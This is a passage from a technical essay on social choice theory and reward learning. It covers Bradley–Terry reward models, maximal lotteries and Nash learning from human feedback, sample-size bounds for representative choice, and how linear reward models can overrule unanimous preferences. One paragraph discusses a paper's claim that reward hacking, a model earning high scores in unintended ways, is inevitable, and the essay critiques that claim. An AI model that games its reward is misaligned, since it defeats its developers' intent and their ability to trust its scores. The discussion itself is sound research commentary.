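In the Luce model, a randomly drawn person prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\lambda_y / (\lambda_y + \lambda_{y'})$, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with $r(y) = \log \lambda_y$. A reward model can therefore describe the whole population perfectly. The cycles in the theorem come from drawing only a few people from that population. They are real disagreements if those people are the principals, but if those people are annotators representing a wider public, the cycles are sampling noise that a reward model should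 smooth away.

The limits on the weights also fit poorly with what language models produce. If the largest weight is ten times the smallest, the worst answer in a list of thousands still beats the best one in 1 comparison out of 11. Real answers include obvious mistakes that almost nobody prefers and many rewordings that people rank together. Liu and colleagues caution that annotators usually rank only a few answers and that training stops before the policy has fully converged. They also cite a documented cycle in a large electorate, so cycles do occur in practice. But a probability close to one in this model is poor evidence of how often cycles occur in judgments of chatbot answers, which somebody would have to measure directly.

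### Choosing by lottery

If every answer loses to some other answer, as in the three-principal cycle, a rule that names a single answer always names one that a majority would swap for another. A rule that returns a probability distribution can avoid this. Write the majority margin of $y$ over $z$ as

$$M(y,z) = P(y \succ z) - P(z \succ y).$$

A maximal lottery is a distribution $p$ over answers that no other distribution beats on average:

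$$\sum_{y,z} p(y)\,q(z)\,M(y,z) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every distribution } q.$$

We can think of this as a game in which two players each submit a distribution, a referee draws one answer from each, and the first player receives the margin from the second. The game is zero-sum, so John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a distribution with this property exists.

For the three-principal cycle, every margin is 1/3 in the direction of the majority. Let the lottery give A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. Its expected margins are

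- $(c - b)/3$ against always answering A,
- $(a - c)/3$ against always answering B,
- $(b - a)/3$ against always answering C.

None of them can be negative, so $c \ge b \ge a \ge c$. All three probabilities must therefore be equal, and the lottery gives each answer a third of the time, as in the optimal strategy for rock, paper, scissors.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, turned the game into a training method, NLHF for short. Instead of a reward model, the developers fit a preference model, which takes two answers and returns the probability that a random person prefers the first. They then look for the policy

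$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a random person prefers an answer drawn from $\pi$ to one drawn from $\pi'$. During training, the policy competes against an opponent, for example a blend of its current and starting versions. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that the solution for a given prompt is the maximal lottery, provided that an indifferent person counts as half a vote for each answer. In practice developers also penalise distance from the base model, which pulls the result away from the pure lottery.

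If a Condorcet winner exists, the lottery always picks it, so for the nine principals it always picks A. If there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, Liu and colleagues show that the lottery chooses among at least three answers. These all belong to the top group, the smallest set of answers whose members each beat everything outside it, but the lottery can leave out some members of that group. In one example with a cycle of four answers, it picks three of them with probability one third each and never picks the fourth, although two thirds of people prefer the fourth to one of the three.

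Exact copies of an answer do no harm, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change the lottery no matter how similar they are to the original. A rewording that beats the current winner by 51 to 49 and also beats every other answer takes all of the winner's probability.

### A test with three colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tried both approaches on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They asked the model for its favourite colour out of red, blue and green. To simulate a population, they collected 2,048 comparisons, each time sampling two colours and a person and recording which colour that person preferred. They trained one copy of the model by ordinary RLHF and another by a self-play method for finding the maximal lottery.

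| Simulated population | RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two people rank red over green over blue, three rank blue over red over green | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
| The same five people, without green | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
| Three people in a cycle | Green always | About 33% each |

The Borda count predicts the RLHF results. In the first population, red has 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, although three of the five people rank blue first. In the cycle, all three colours tie, and green won by chance.

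The training methods reached the results the theory predicts, but the experiment gives little evidence about realistic use. There were only three possible answers, each a single word. The self-play method also had an easier task than RLHF, because it took the share of people preferring each colour directly from the data, while RLHF first had to learn a reward model. With real text, NLHF would have to learn a preference model covering pairs that nobody has compared, and that model could be wrong too.

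Maura-Rivero and colleagues also conclude from the first two rows that maximal lotteries satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. Removing green made no difference there because blue beat both of the other colours. In a cycle, however, a third answer can change how often a model gives A rather than B. With A, B and C available, the lottery gives A and B equally often, but without C it always gives A, because A beats B by two to one.

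### Which of Arrow's conditions does a lottery give up?

Arrow's theorem covers rules that rank the answers, so it doesn't apply to a rule that returns a lottery. But we could treat the lotteries themselves as the options and rank them collectively. Maura-Rivero and colleagues summarise a 2020 theorem by Brandl and Brandt that comes close to this.

In that theorem, people have preferences over lotteries, and these preferences must meet certain conditions. For instance, small changes in the probabilities can't reverse a strict preference, and anyone who prefers lottery $p$ to lottery $q$ must also prefer any mixture of the two to $q$. Independence now requires that if each person compares the lotteries over A and B the same way in two profiles, the collective comparisons of those lotteries must also be the same in both. With some further technical assumptions, exactly one rule satisfies independence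 and unanimity and treats everyone equally, and the lottery it puts on top is the maximal lottery.

The cycle does not violate this version of independence. The collective prefers A to B by two to one whether or not C is available, so C's availability changes only the final choice.

The rule drops Arrow's social ordering condition, because it doesn't require the collective preference to be transitive. That preference still ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A when each is certain, but there is a lottery that no other option beats, which is enough to make a choice. The rule also gives up part of unrestricted domain, because it allows people only some preferences over lotteries. Neither loss seems to matter much for a chatbot, which has to produce an answer and has little use for a complete ranking.

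### A lottery doesn't give minorities their share

The lottery splits its probability equally in the three-principal cycle, but it does not generally give answers in proportion to their support. Suppose 51% of people prefer A, 49% prefer B, and there are no other answers. A lottery that gives B with probability $b$ has an expected margin of $-0.02b$ against always answering A. Only $b = 0$ avoids a loss, so the maximal lottery always gives A, and 49% of people never get the answer they prefer. If two people in a hundred switched from A to B, it would always give B.

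RLHF favours A only slightly here unless the developers optimise hard. The fitted reward of A exceeds that of B by only 0.04. If the base model produces both equally often, the model produces A 51% of the time after the policy step at optimisation strength $\beta = 1$, and 55% at $\beta = 5$.

Even in a cycle, the lottery's probabilities don't match the population's shares. In a cycle of three, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If 40% of people share principal 1's ranking, 35% principal 2's and 25% principal 3's, the lottery gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%, so C appears more often than B even though fewer people rank it first.

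Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, asked whether a different payoff could fix this. They keep the game but replace each preference probability $P(y \succ z)$ with $\Psi(P(y \succ z))$, for some fixed smooth function $\Psi$. For a population that follows the Bradley–Terry model, their target is the policy that gives each answer with probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. If there are only two answers and 51% of people prefer A to B, the target policy gives A 51% of the time and B 49%. They prove that no $\Psi$ makes the target the only equilibrium for every such population.

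Payoffs that respect majorities fail to match the target distribution because a Bradley–Terry population without ties always has a Condorcet winner, and these payoffs select it every time. The theorem shows that payoffs that ignore majorities also fail. In the general form of the theorem, the target gives answer $i$ the probability $\pi_i > 0$. The payoff for playing $i$ against a different answer $j$ is $f(\pi_i/\pi_j)$, with $f$ smooth, and the payoff for playing an answer against itself is a constant $C$. Neither $f$ nor $C$ may depend on the target or on the number of answers $n$. The payoff uses only the ratio $\pi_i/\pi_j$ because comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model reveal only ratios.

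The proof begins with the fact that if the target is the only equilibrium, it must earn the same payoff $t$ against every answer $j$:

$$\sum_{i \ne j} \pi_i\, f(\pi_i/\pi_j) + C\pi_j = t.$$

This must hold for every target. Shift a little probability from one answer to another, and compare how the equations for two other answers $j$ and $k$ change. Writing $h(x)$ for the derivative of $x f(x)$, the comparison shows that $h(x/\pi_j) - h(x/\pi_k)$ doesn't depend on $x$. Only a logarithm plus a constant behaves like this, which leaves

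$$f(x) = a \log x + b + \frac{c}{x}.$$

Put this back into the equation, and the terms that vary with $j$ are

$$-a \log \pi_j + \big(C - b + (n-1)c\big)\pi_j.$$

They can be equal for all $j$ and every target only if $a = 0$ and $C = b - (n-1)c$. Since $C$ can't depend on $n$, $c$ must be zero and $C$ must equal $b$. But then all payoffs are the same, every policy is an equilibrium, and the target isn't the only one. ∎

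The proof also shows that we can avoid the impossibility by letting the payoffs depend on $n$, with $b = 0$, $c = -1$ and $C = n - 1$. For the 51 to 49 split, a player then earns 1 for matching the opponent's answer and loses about 1 for a mismatch, and the equilibrium is exactly 51% and 49%. But nobody knows how many answers a language model could give, and this game rewards copying the opponent instead of giving an answer that people prefer.

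Adding a penalty for diverging from the base model is another change the theorem doesn't cover. Suppose there are two answers, the base model gives each equally often, and the penalty is 0.25 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence. NLHF then gives A 51% of the time when the split is 51 to 49 in A's favor, but only 83% of the time when it is 90 to 10. The penalty keeps the model from always giving the same answer, but no single penalty strength makes the output frequencies match both splits.

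Using several reward models makes it easier to match the observed preference shares. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that fit a small set of reward models whose combined choices reproduce the observed disagreement, then draw one at random to produce each answer. For the three-principal cycle, using one reward model per principal, each a third of the time, reproduces every two-to-one majority exactly. Cycles are therefore a problem only when a single reward model has to represent all the principals.

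Whether a model should give answers in proportion to how many people favor them depends on the prompt. There is a good case for sometimes expressing a political opinion that 49% of people hold, but no case for sometimes giving the wrong dose of a medicine because 49% of people believe it is right.

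## What changes when only a sample of people and questions is heard?

Arrow's theorem is about rules that use every principal's ranking of every option. AI developers only hear from a small group of annotators, each of whom judges a few of the questions the model will face, but the model answers everybody's questions. The sample may misrepresent the population. The result also depends partly on chance, which might offer a way around the impossibility.

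Tianyi Qiu's *Representative Social Choice* describes this situation with four components:

- Issues: each issue is a question with $N$ possible outcomes to rank. Some issues are more important than others, so each has its own probability of entering the sample.
- A population: every member has a ranking of the outcomes of every issue.
- A sample $S$: each entry pairs a randomly drawn issue with one random person's ranking of its outcomes.
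- A set $K$ of positions: a position is a collective ranking for every issue, and the rule must choose one from $K$.

Arrow's theorem has no counterpart to $K$, because it allows a rule to return any ranking. A language model can't adopt every combination of rankings, since training that changes its answer to one question tends to change its answers to similar ones.

### How large must the sample be?

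Suppose every issue is a yes-or-no question. Qiu scores a position $k$ by how many people agree with it on average:

$$U(k) = \mathbb{E}_{i}\big[P(\text{a random person agrees with } k \text{ on issue } i)\big].$$

The rule picks the position in $K$ that agrees with the most judgments in the sample. If $K$ contains enough positions, the rule can overfit, because one of them may match the sample by luck and do much worse in the population.

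The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, measures how flexible $K$ is by the size of the largest set of issues on which $K$ can produce every pattern of yes and no. For example, suppose each issue is whether one answer is better than another, and $K$ contains every ranking of answers A, B and C. The rankings produce all four patterns on any two of the three pairs. There are eight patterns on all three pairs, but no ranking can produce the two that are cycles, so the VC dimension is 2. For 100 answers it is 99, although there are 4,950 pairs.

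Write $d$ for the VC dimension. Then, for some constant $c$, a sample of size

$$|S| \ge \frac{c}{\varepsilon^2}\, d\,\Big(\log d + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)$$

is enough to ensure, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, that every position's agreement with the sample is within $\varepsilon$ of its agreement with the population. The position that the rule picks can therefore be at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one in $K$. It may do $\varepsilon$ worse in the population than in the sample, and the best one may do $\varepsilon$ better.

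This is a standard result from machine learning, where each example has one correct label, but here people disagree about the label. Qiu's proof therefore splits each issue into a "yes" copy and a "no" copy, so that each copy has one correct label, and weights the copies by the share of people who give each answer. A position gives the same answer to both copies, so the split doesn't change the VC dimension.

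The bound doesn't depend on the size of the population, so a model that serves a billion people needs no larger sample than one that serves a million, if the developers draw people and questions at random.

However, the guarantee covers a rule that maximises agreement, whereas the standard reward model matches each answer's average win rate. For the nine principals who split 5 to 4 over A and B, the ranking A, B, C agrees with 70% of all pairwise judgments. The standard reward model returns B, A, C, which agrees with 67%. More data won't close this gap, because the model would still be fitted to average win rates.

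High average agreement can also hide a group that always loses. If the same 60% of people outvote the same 40% on every issue, the best position averages 60% agreement, and the minority never gets its way. A perfectly representative sample gives the same result.

With more than two outcomes, a rule can give each position points for how closely it matches the sampled rankings. Qiu proves that a sample of order

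$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(|I|\,N \log N + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)$$

then suffices, where $|I|$ is the number of issues. This grows with the number of issues because it assumes nothing about how they are related. A chatbot faces an unlimited supply of questions, so a useful guarantee has to come from limits on what the model can express. Large neural networks are flexible enough to fit almost any labels on a training set, so bounds of this type give little assurance about them.

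### With three outcomes the impossibility returns

Any sample can be unrepresentative by chance, so Qiu restates Arrow's conditions to hold with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as the sample grows. For example, if 51% of people prefer X to Y, a random sample of 1,000 people will fail to show a majority for X about a quarter of the time. The chance of this falls to about 2% with 10,000 people and below one in a billion with 100,000.

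When $K$ contains every combination of rankings, the conditions are as follows, where "reliably" means with a probability of this kind:

- Probabilistic unanimity: if everyone prefers X to Y, the rule reliably ranks X above Y.
- Probabilistic IIA: if two populations differ on only one issue, and the same share of people prefers X to Y in both, the rule reliably ranks X and Y the same way in both.
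- Convergence: unless the population splits exactly evenly between X and Y, the rule reliably settles on one order for them.

Qiu's weak theorem is that, with three or more outcomes, no rule meets all three conditions for every population.

The list doesn't need a ban on dictators, because the sample doesn't record who gave each ranking. Suppose a group with less than half of the population could always get whichever of X and Y it preferred. The rule would treat any other group of the same size in the same way, so a second group with no members in common would have the same power. If the two groups disagreed, both would have to get their preferred option, which is impossible.

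The contradiction appears when three equal groups replace the three principals in the Condorcet cycle, so that each majority is two thirds of the population. We assume for now that the rule treats all pairs alike. Convergence means that each pair gets a definite order, and by IIA that order depends only on the share of people on each side. The two-thirds majorities must therefore win on all three pairs or lose on all three. If they win, the rule ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A. If they lose, all three orders are reversed, which is also a cycle, so neither result is a ranking.

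This argument does not use unanimity, but it assumes that the rule treats all pairs of options alike. Without that assumption, a rule could return A, B, C whatever the sample and still satisfy both IIA and convergence. Unanimity excludes that rule. In the full proof, Qiu divides the population into an odd number of equal groups, each with one shared ranking, so that no pair can tie. By convergence, the rule approaches a fixed ranking for each such population. It then behaves like an ordinary aggregation rule with one voter per group, so Arrow's theorem applies. Arrow's proof uses unanimity to extend a group's power from one pair of options to every pair, so the full proof doesn't need the assumption about pairs.

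Randomness does help if we give up convergence. A rule could copy the ranking of one randomly drawn person. This rule respects unanimity. Its chance of ranking A above B equals the share of people who do so, so it also satisfies IIA if we restate that condition in terms of chances. But if 60% of people prefer A to B and the rest prefer B to A, it will rank B above A 40% of the time, however large the sample. Qiu includes convergence to exclude indecisive rules like this one.

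Convergence is a strict condition, and the Borda count violates it. Suppose two thirds of people rank A over B over C and the rest rank B over C over A. A and B then have equal Borda scores, although two thirds prefer A to B, so chance determines which one leads in a sample. An idealised reward model has the same problem. But it arises only when the proportions produce an exact tie in the rule's scores. A weaker condition could make an exception for such ties, though the Borda count would still violate IIA.

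### When the model can't express every position

Under the weak theorem, the rule can choose any combination of rankings. The strong theorem also covers restricted sets $K$, which requires a way to describe how much freedom $K$ leaves.

Qiu calls the order "X above Y" privileged on an issue if, whenever $K$ contains a position that ranks Y above X on that issue, $K$ also contains the position obtained by swapping X and Y and changing nothing else. The privilege graph of an issue has a point for each outcome and an arrow from X to Y if "X above Y" is privileged.

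Qiu's example is a jury that ranks three sentences (acquittal, community service and prison) for each of three defendants. The first stole $5,000, the second stole $50,000, and the third committed fraud. The jury thinks it unfair to punish the smaller burglary more harshly than the larger one. Moving a lighter sentence up the first defendant's ranking can't break this rule, but moving a heavier one up might. The arrows for the first defendant therefore run only from acquittal to service and from service to prison. For the second defendant, they run only from prison to service and from service to acquittal. The fraud is unrelated to the burglaries, so the jury can rank the sentences for it in any order, and every pair has arrows in both directions.

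Only the fraud case has a cycle of three arrows, from acquittal to service to prison and back to acquittal. Such a cycle gives the rule complete freedom over the three outcomes. Start with the order acquittal, service, prison. The arrow from prison to acquittal allows us to swap those two, which gives prison, service, acquittal. From there the other two arrows lead to

- prison, acquittal, service, and then service, acquittal, prison;
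- service, prison, acquittal, and then acquittal, prison, service.

These swaps produce all six orders, and further swaps lead back to the starting order. So if $K$ contains one of these orders, it contains all six, with everything else unchanged. The same holds for longer cycles.

Qiu derives this from a lemma that privilege is transitive, so that arrows from X to Y and from Y to Z imply one from X to Z. The lemma is false as stated. Suppose there is one issue and $K$ contains only the orders Z-X-Y, Y-X-Z and X-Y-Z. "X above Y" and "Y above Z" are both privileged, but "X above Z" is not, because swapping X and Z in the first order gives X-Z-Y, which is not in $K$. The theorem still holds because it only needs the lemma for cycles, where the lemma is true.

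The strong theorem is that no rule meets unanimity, IIA and convergence for every population if at least one issue has a cycle of three or more arrows. IIA and convergence now apply only to pairs with arrows in both directions, and unanimity compares only positions in $K$ that differ by one swap.

The proof uses three outcomes from the cycle and a population in which two thirds prefer acquittal to service and one third prefers the reverse. By convergence, one side must prevail. If the one third prevails against everyone else, then, as in Arrow's proof, it has the power to decide every pair among the three outcomes. This is impossible because another group of the same size would have the same power.

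So the two thirds must get their way, and by the same spreading argument they do so whatever the others prefer. Now divide them and give the population these rankings:

| Share | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/9 | Acquittal | Service | Prison |
| 4/9 | Prison | Acquittal | Service |
| 1/3 | Service | Prison | Acquittal |

The first two groups together make up two thirds, so the rule ranks acquittal above service. If it ranks acquittal above prison, it follows the 2/9 against everyone else. If it ranks prison above acquittal, then prison is also above service, which only the 4/9 want. In both cases a group smaller than half gets its way against everyone else, and we have the same contradiction. ∎

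Cycles of two arrows are harmless because a majority vote can settle a single pair. If the jury must always rank acquittal first but may put service and prison in either order, a rule that lets the majority choose between service and prison meets all the conditions. IIA must first be amended to exempt exact ties, as convergence does, because two samples from an evenly split population will often disagree. Qiu generalises this construction. For every privilege graph without a longer cycle, there is at least one set $K$, with that graph or one with more arrows, for which some rule meets all the conditions. It is an open question whether such a rule exists for every such $K$.

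The drawback of this escape is that this jury will still rank acquittal first even if the whole population would rather see the defendant in prison than acquitted. That doesn't count as a breach of unanimity, because every position in $K$ also ranks acquittal first. Whoever chose the contents of $K$ settled the matter in advance.

Qiu suggests that language models have privileged orders of this kind, since their earlier training gives them default answers and a tendency to treat similar cases alike. Qiu adds that these tendencies are less clear-cut than rules for a jury. I doubt the tendencies remove the problem, because the theorem applies if there is even one question on which training could put three answers in any order without changing the model's other answers. A capable model probably has many such questions.

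### The claimed trilemma of representativeness, tractability and robustness

None of these results limits computing time. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, claim a further impossibility that does. They argue that no RLHF system can have all three of the following properties:

- Representativeness: the system's estimate of how much people value its policy, averaged over the population, is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth.
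- Tractability: the number of samples and the amount of computing grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.
- Robustness: under a randomly drawn disturbance, such as corrupted data or an unfamiliar kind of prompt, the policy's average value stays above a minimum $V_{\min}$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

The paper lacks the proof announced in its abstract that small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ require on the order of $2^{d}$ operations, where $d$ is the number of dimensions that describe a context. It has an "Informal Trilemma Statement" followed by arguments for each pair of properties, and its limitations section refers to "complexity sketches".

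The informal statement is also too strong for these definitions. Representativeness requires only an accurate estimate of an average, which polling can easily provide. If people can report their values on a scale from 0 to 1, about 38,000 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate the average for one policy to within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence, whatever the size of the population. Sahoo and colleagues say that true global representation takes 10 to 100 million samples, but that figure doesn't follow from their definition. If $V_{\min}$ is low enough for a very cautious policy to stay above it under every disturbance, that policy is also robust, and a developer can have all three properties at once. Proving an impossibility theorem would require premises that exclude such cases.

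Their argument for exponential complexity concerns a harder task, finding the policy that does best under the worst possible disturbance. They say that finding the worst disturbance is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. But the definition of robustness uses randomly drawn disturbances and doesn't require the best policy.

The figure $2^d$ is plausible if nothing a model learns about one context helps with another. Fifty yes-or-no features give about a quadrillion contexts, and a model that could treat each one separately would have a VC dimension of that size. If the model compares answers by a weighted sum of 50 features, its VC dimension is at most 50. The number of samples needed therefore depends on how much structure people's values have, which is an empirical question. Finding the best weights may still take a lot of computation.

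Sahoo and colleagues are right that developers often reduce noise by choosing annotators who agree with one another, which excludes people with other views. They are also right that recruiting more widely gives saboteurs more opportunities to corrupt the data. Their advice to state which property a project has sacrificed is sensible even without a theorem.

### How much communication does agreement take?

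Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves formal bounds. The model has $N$ agents, some human and some AI, and $M$ objectives. Each objective is a function $f_j$ that gives every possible state of the world a number between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and private information, and exchange messages. They reach agreement when, for every objective, any two agents' expectations of $f_j$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ with probability above $1 - \delta$.

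The lower bounds are worst-case results, which means that they hold for some choice of objectives and starting beliefs. Here $\nu$, which is at most 1, is a minimum distance between the agents' starting beliefs, and $D$ is the number of states in the smallest state space:

| Ways of communicating that the bound covers | Bits needed, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| All | $MN^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
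| Those that leave the agents' beliefs closer together than they began, by a set factor | $MN^2\,(\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon))$ |
| Those that first build shared starting beliefs, using messages that each shift the odds by a limited factor | $MN^2\,(D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon))$ |

Nayebi also proves that agents with unlimited computing power can reach agreement within $O\left(MN^2D_{\max} + M^3N^7/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)\right)$ messages, where $D_{\max}$ is the number of states in the largest state space.

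The factor $N^2$ in the lower bounds is doubtful. In the extended version, Nayebi (2025) applies a known bound for two agents to every pair and adds up the results, but one message can help many pairs at once. In the proof's example, the agents have to agree on the sum of their private numbers. If the sum is rescaled to an average, so that it stays between 0 and 1, and there are 1,000 agents with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each agent can send its number to a central agent in 8 bits, and the central agent can send the average back in 8 bits. This takes about 16,000 bits in total and brings everyone's expectations within 0.01 of each other. Doubling the number of agents roughly doubles the number of bits, whereas a bound proportional to $N^2$ would quadruple. The example therefore doesn't show that the factor $N^2$ is necessary, though some other objective might require it.

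The second bound adds little to the first. Since $\nu \le 1$, it can at most double the total when $\varepsilon \le 1/2$ (with base-2 logarithms), and the bounds ignore constant factors.

The third bound would matter most, because $D$ can be extremely large, but it depends heavily on the restriction on messages. Suppose the agents' combined information identifies the true state. If each agent announced what it knows, everyone would know the value of every objective exactly, whatever they believed at the start. Each announcement would take at most $\log_2 D$ bits, or about 50 bits for a quadrillion states. The bound does not cover such announcements because they rule out some states completely, and the allowed messages can only make states less likely.

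Agents with limited computing power do worse. For two such agents with very loose standards of agreement, Nayebi calculates an upper bound on the number of steps a particular protocol would need, and that bound has about 19 trillion digits. A better protocol might need far fewer steps.

Nayebi proves a lower bound for protocols in which agents estimate each other's beliefs by sampling. If two agents' beliefs differ only about a very rare state, they may need a huge number of samples before they come across it. This point is sound, and it applies to testing too, since a failure that occurs once in a million prompts has only a 0.1% chance of appearing among 1,000 test prompts. Nayebi then concludes that "reward hacking is globally inevitable", where reward hacking means that a model earns high scores in ways its developers didn't intend. That step is informal, because Nayebi's mathematical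 setup includes no policy that pursues a reward. Nayebi's practical advice, to concentrate testing on the situations where failure would do most harm, depends only on the point about rare states.

The broader conclusion, that encoding all human values is intractable, is also an interpretation. The bounds grow in proportion to $M$, the number of objectives, so they are about a hundred times as large for a hundred objectives as for one. They grow exponentially only if $M$ does, and the theorem doesn't establish how many separate objectives human values amount to.

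Nayebi's agents may still want different things after they come to share an estimate of each objective. Ana and Ben, the siblings who disagreed about a medical test, could agree on exactly how each possible answer would affect each of them and still rank the answers differently. They would then need a rule for aggregating their preferences, and Sen's theorem would still apply.

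## Can a trained reward model overrule a unanimous preference?

When every principal prefers one answer to another, the idealised reward model ranks the preferred answer higher because it orders answers by Borda score. But the idealised model can set each answer's score independently. A real reward model has to score answers that nobody has judged, so it computes all its scores from the same parameters. This can make it reverse a preference that all the principals share.

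### Answers as points, preferences as directions

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest model with shared parameters, which they call linear social choice. An embedding turns each answer $y$ into a list of $d$ numbers, $x_y$, which we can picture as a point in $d$-dimensional space. The reward is a weighted sum of these numbers:

$$r_\theta(y) = \langle \theta, x_y \rangle = \theta_1 x_{y,1} + \dots + \theta_d x_{y,d}.$$

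The weights $\theta$ define a direction in the space, and answers farther along that direction get a higher reward. Each principal also has a direction, unknown to the developers, and prefers answers that lie farther along it. Halpern and colleagues note that this setup matches one way of building a reward model, in which developers remove the last layer of a pretrained language model, freeze the rest, and train only a linear layer on top.

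Ge and colleagues ask for two properties:

- Unanimity: if every principal prefers $y$ to $y'$, then $r_\theta(y) > r_\theta(y')$.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and some direction produces that ranking, then the learned reward produces it too.

The second property mentions directions because some rankings can't be produced by any direction. If three answers lie on a line, the middle one can never come first. The majority's ranking can be one that no direction produces, even when every principal's own ranking comes from a direction. In an example with three features, six answers lie one unit from the origin, two on each axis, and a seventh lies at (1/4, 1/4, 1/4). Three principals each rank a different axis answer first and the seventh answer second, so a majority prefers the seventh to each of the others. But no direction ranks the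 seventh first, because its reward is a quarter of $\theta_1 + \theta_2 + \theta_3$, which is always less than the largest of the three weights in absolute value, and one of the axis answers has a reward equal to that largest absolute value.

Majority consistency already fails with free scores, as in the nine-principal example, whereas unanimity fails only once answers share parameters.

### The theorem

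Ge and colleagues consider every rule that picks $\theta$ by minimising a total loss

$$\sum_{y \ne y'} n_{y \succ y'}\; \ell\big(r_\theta(y') - r_\theta(y)\big),$$

where $n_{y \succ y'}$ is the number of principals who prefer $y$ to $y'$. The Bradley–Terry fit uses $\ell(t) = \log(1 + e^t)$. They prove that the rule violates both properties, for some set of answers and some principals, whenever $\ell$ takes a value below $\ell(0)$ somewhere and is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex. This covers most of the losses that developers would consider. The theorem also assumes that every principal ranks every answer, so the failure doesn't come from a lack of data.

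To see why free scores avoid the problem, let $W(y)$ be the average win rate of answer $y$ and $W_\theta(y)$ the average win rate that the reward model predicts. When all pairs count equally, the derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss is zero if

$$\sum_y x_y\,\big(W_\theta(y) - W(y)\big) = 0.$$

If each answer's score can be set freely, the bracket has to be zero for each answer separately, which gives the Borda ranking and so respects unanimity. A linear reward has to satisfy only $d$ equations, one per feature, however many answers there are. Errors on different answers can then cancel out, most easily when the answers lie close together.

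A linear reward can sometimes be as flexible as scoring each answer independently. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, point out that it can match any reward differences between three answers that don't lie on a line. With $d$ features, it can do the same for up to $d+1$ answers in general position, meaning no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on. A reward model with thousands of features therefore has plenty of freedom to score a handful of answers to one prompt, but it uses the same weights for every prompt.

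### One principal and three answers

Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failure with a single principal. Suppose the principal's direction is (0.5, 1) and the answers are A at (1, 0), B at (0, 0) and C at (−0.01, 0.01). The principal scores them 0.5, 0 and 0.005, and so ranks them A, C, B. Suppose also that the reward direction must have length one.

The Bradley–Terry fit ends at about (1.00, 0.004). It gives A a reward of 1, B a reward of 0 and C a reward of −0.01, which reverses the principal's preference for C over B. The loss at the fit compares with the loss at the principal's own direction, rescaled to length one, as follows:

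| Comparison | Loss at the fit | Loss at the principal's direction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.313 | 0.494 |
| A over C | 0.311 | 0.496 |
| C over B | 0.698 | 0.691 |
| Total | 1.322 | 1.681 |

To rank C above B, the reward direction would have to turn more than 45 degrees away from the horizontal axis, which would shrink A's lead over both other answers. Because B and C are so close together, their comparison can change the total loss by at most 0.014 and has almost no effect on the fit. Hollender and Kraiczy describe the fixed length as a budget, most of which goes to comparisons that are common or involve distant answers.

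The error is only 0.01 between two nearly identical answers, but it grows as the reward model scores new answers farther away. For example, the principal would give an answer at (−1, 1) a score of 0.5, the same as A, while the fitted reward gives it about −1.

### Disagreement creates its own limit

With only one principal, the failure depends on the length limit. Without that limit, training could make $\theta$ ever longer in the principal's direction, which would push every term of the loss towards zero. Disagreement among several principals also limits the gap in reward. If some prefer A to B and others prefer B to A, the loss contains both $\log(1 + e^{-t})$ and $\log(1 + e^{t})$, where $t$ is A's reward minus B's, so a large gap in either direction makes the loss large.

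Ge and colleagues prove their theorem with six answers, three of them near-copies of the other three. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) note in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the published proof uses one wrong direction, which is easy to correct. The direction (1, 1) doesn't give the majority its intended ranking, but a steeper one does.

Four answers are enough. Suppose two principals have the direction (1, 2) and a third has the direction (−1, 0), with no limit on the length of $\theta$. The Bradley–Terry fit ends at about (0.33, 0.21), with these results:

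| Answer | Position | True average win rate | Predicted average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | (2, 1) | 67% | 66% |
| J | (1, 1) | 56% | 56% |
| K | (0, 0) | 22% | 39% |
| L | (−0.01, 0.01) | 56% | 39% |

All three principals prefer L to K, but the reward model ranks K very slightly higher. It treats K and L as almost the same answer and gets their combined win rate right, so its large errors on the two cancel. Majority consistency also fails, because the direction (1, 2) would produce the majority's ranking (H, J, L, K).

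### Would a more flexible reward model help?

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both properties can still fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree $d$, not just linear ones, even with two features and three principals. Their theorem covers every loss that is strictly convex, bounded below and rising at zero, which includes the Bradley–Terry loss.

Their proof uses two principals who care only about the first feature, $x$, and one who cares only about the second, $y$. It has four steps:

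1. Put two answers, $c_0$ and $c_1$, at the same point, the origin. Let the majority and the third principal disagree about every other pair. If every position had a free score, exactly one set of scores would minimise the loss, with $c_1$ at 0 and the rest rising in the majority's order.
2. Place the other answers so that the polynomial $-x-y$ gives them exactly these scores. This leaves enough freedom to put $d+1$ answers on each of $d$ parallel lines that miss the origin, while keeping the principals' rankings as they were.
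3. Show that no other polynomial of degree $d$ does as well. A rival would have to give the same scores, so the difference between the two polynomials would be zero at every answer. A polynomial of degree $d$ that is zero at $d+1$ points on a line is zero along the whole line. One that is zero on all $d$ lines has no degree left to spare, and since it is also zero at the origin, it must be zero everywhere.
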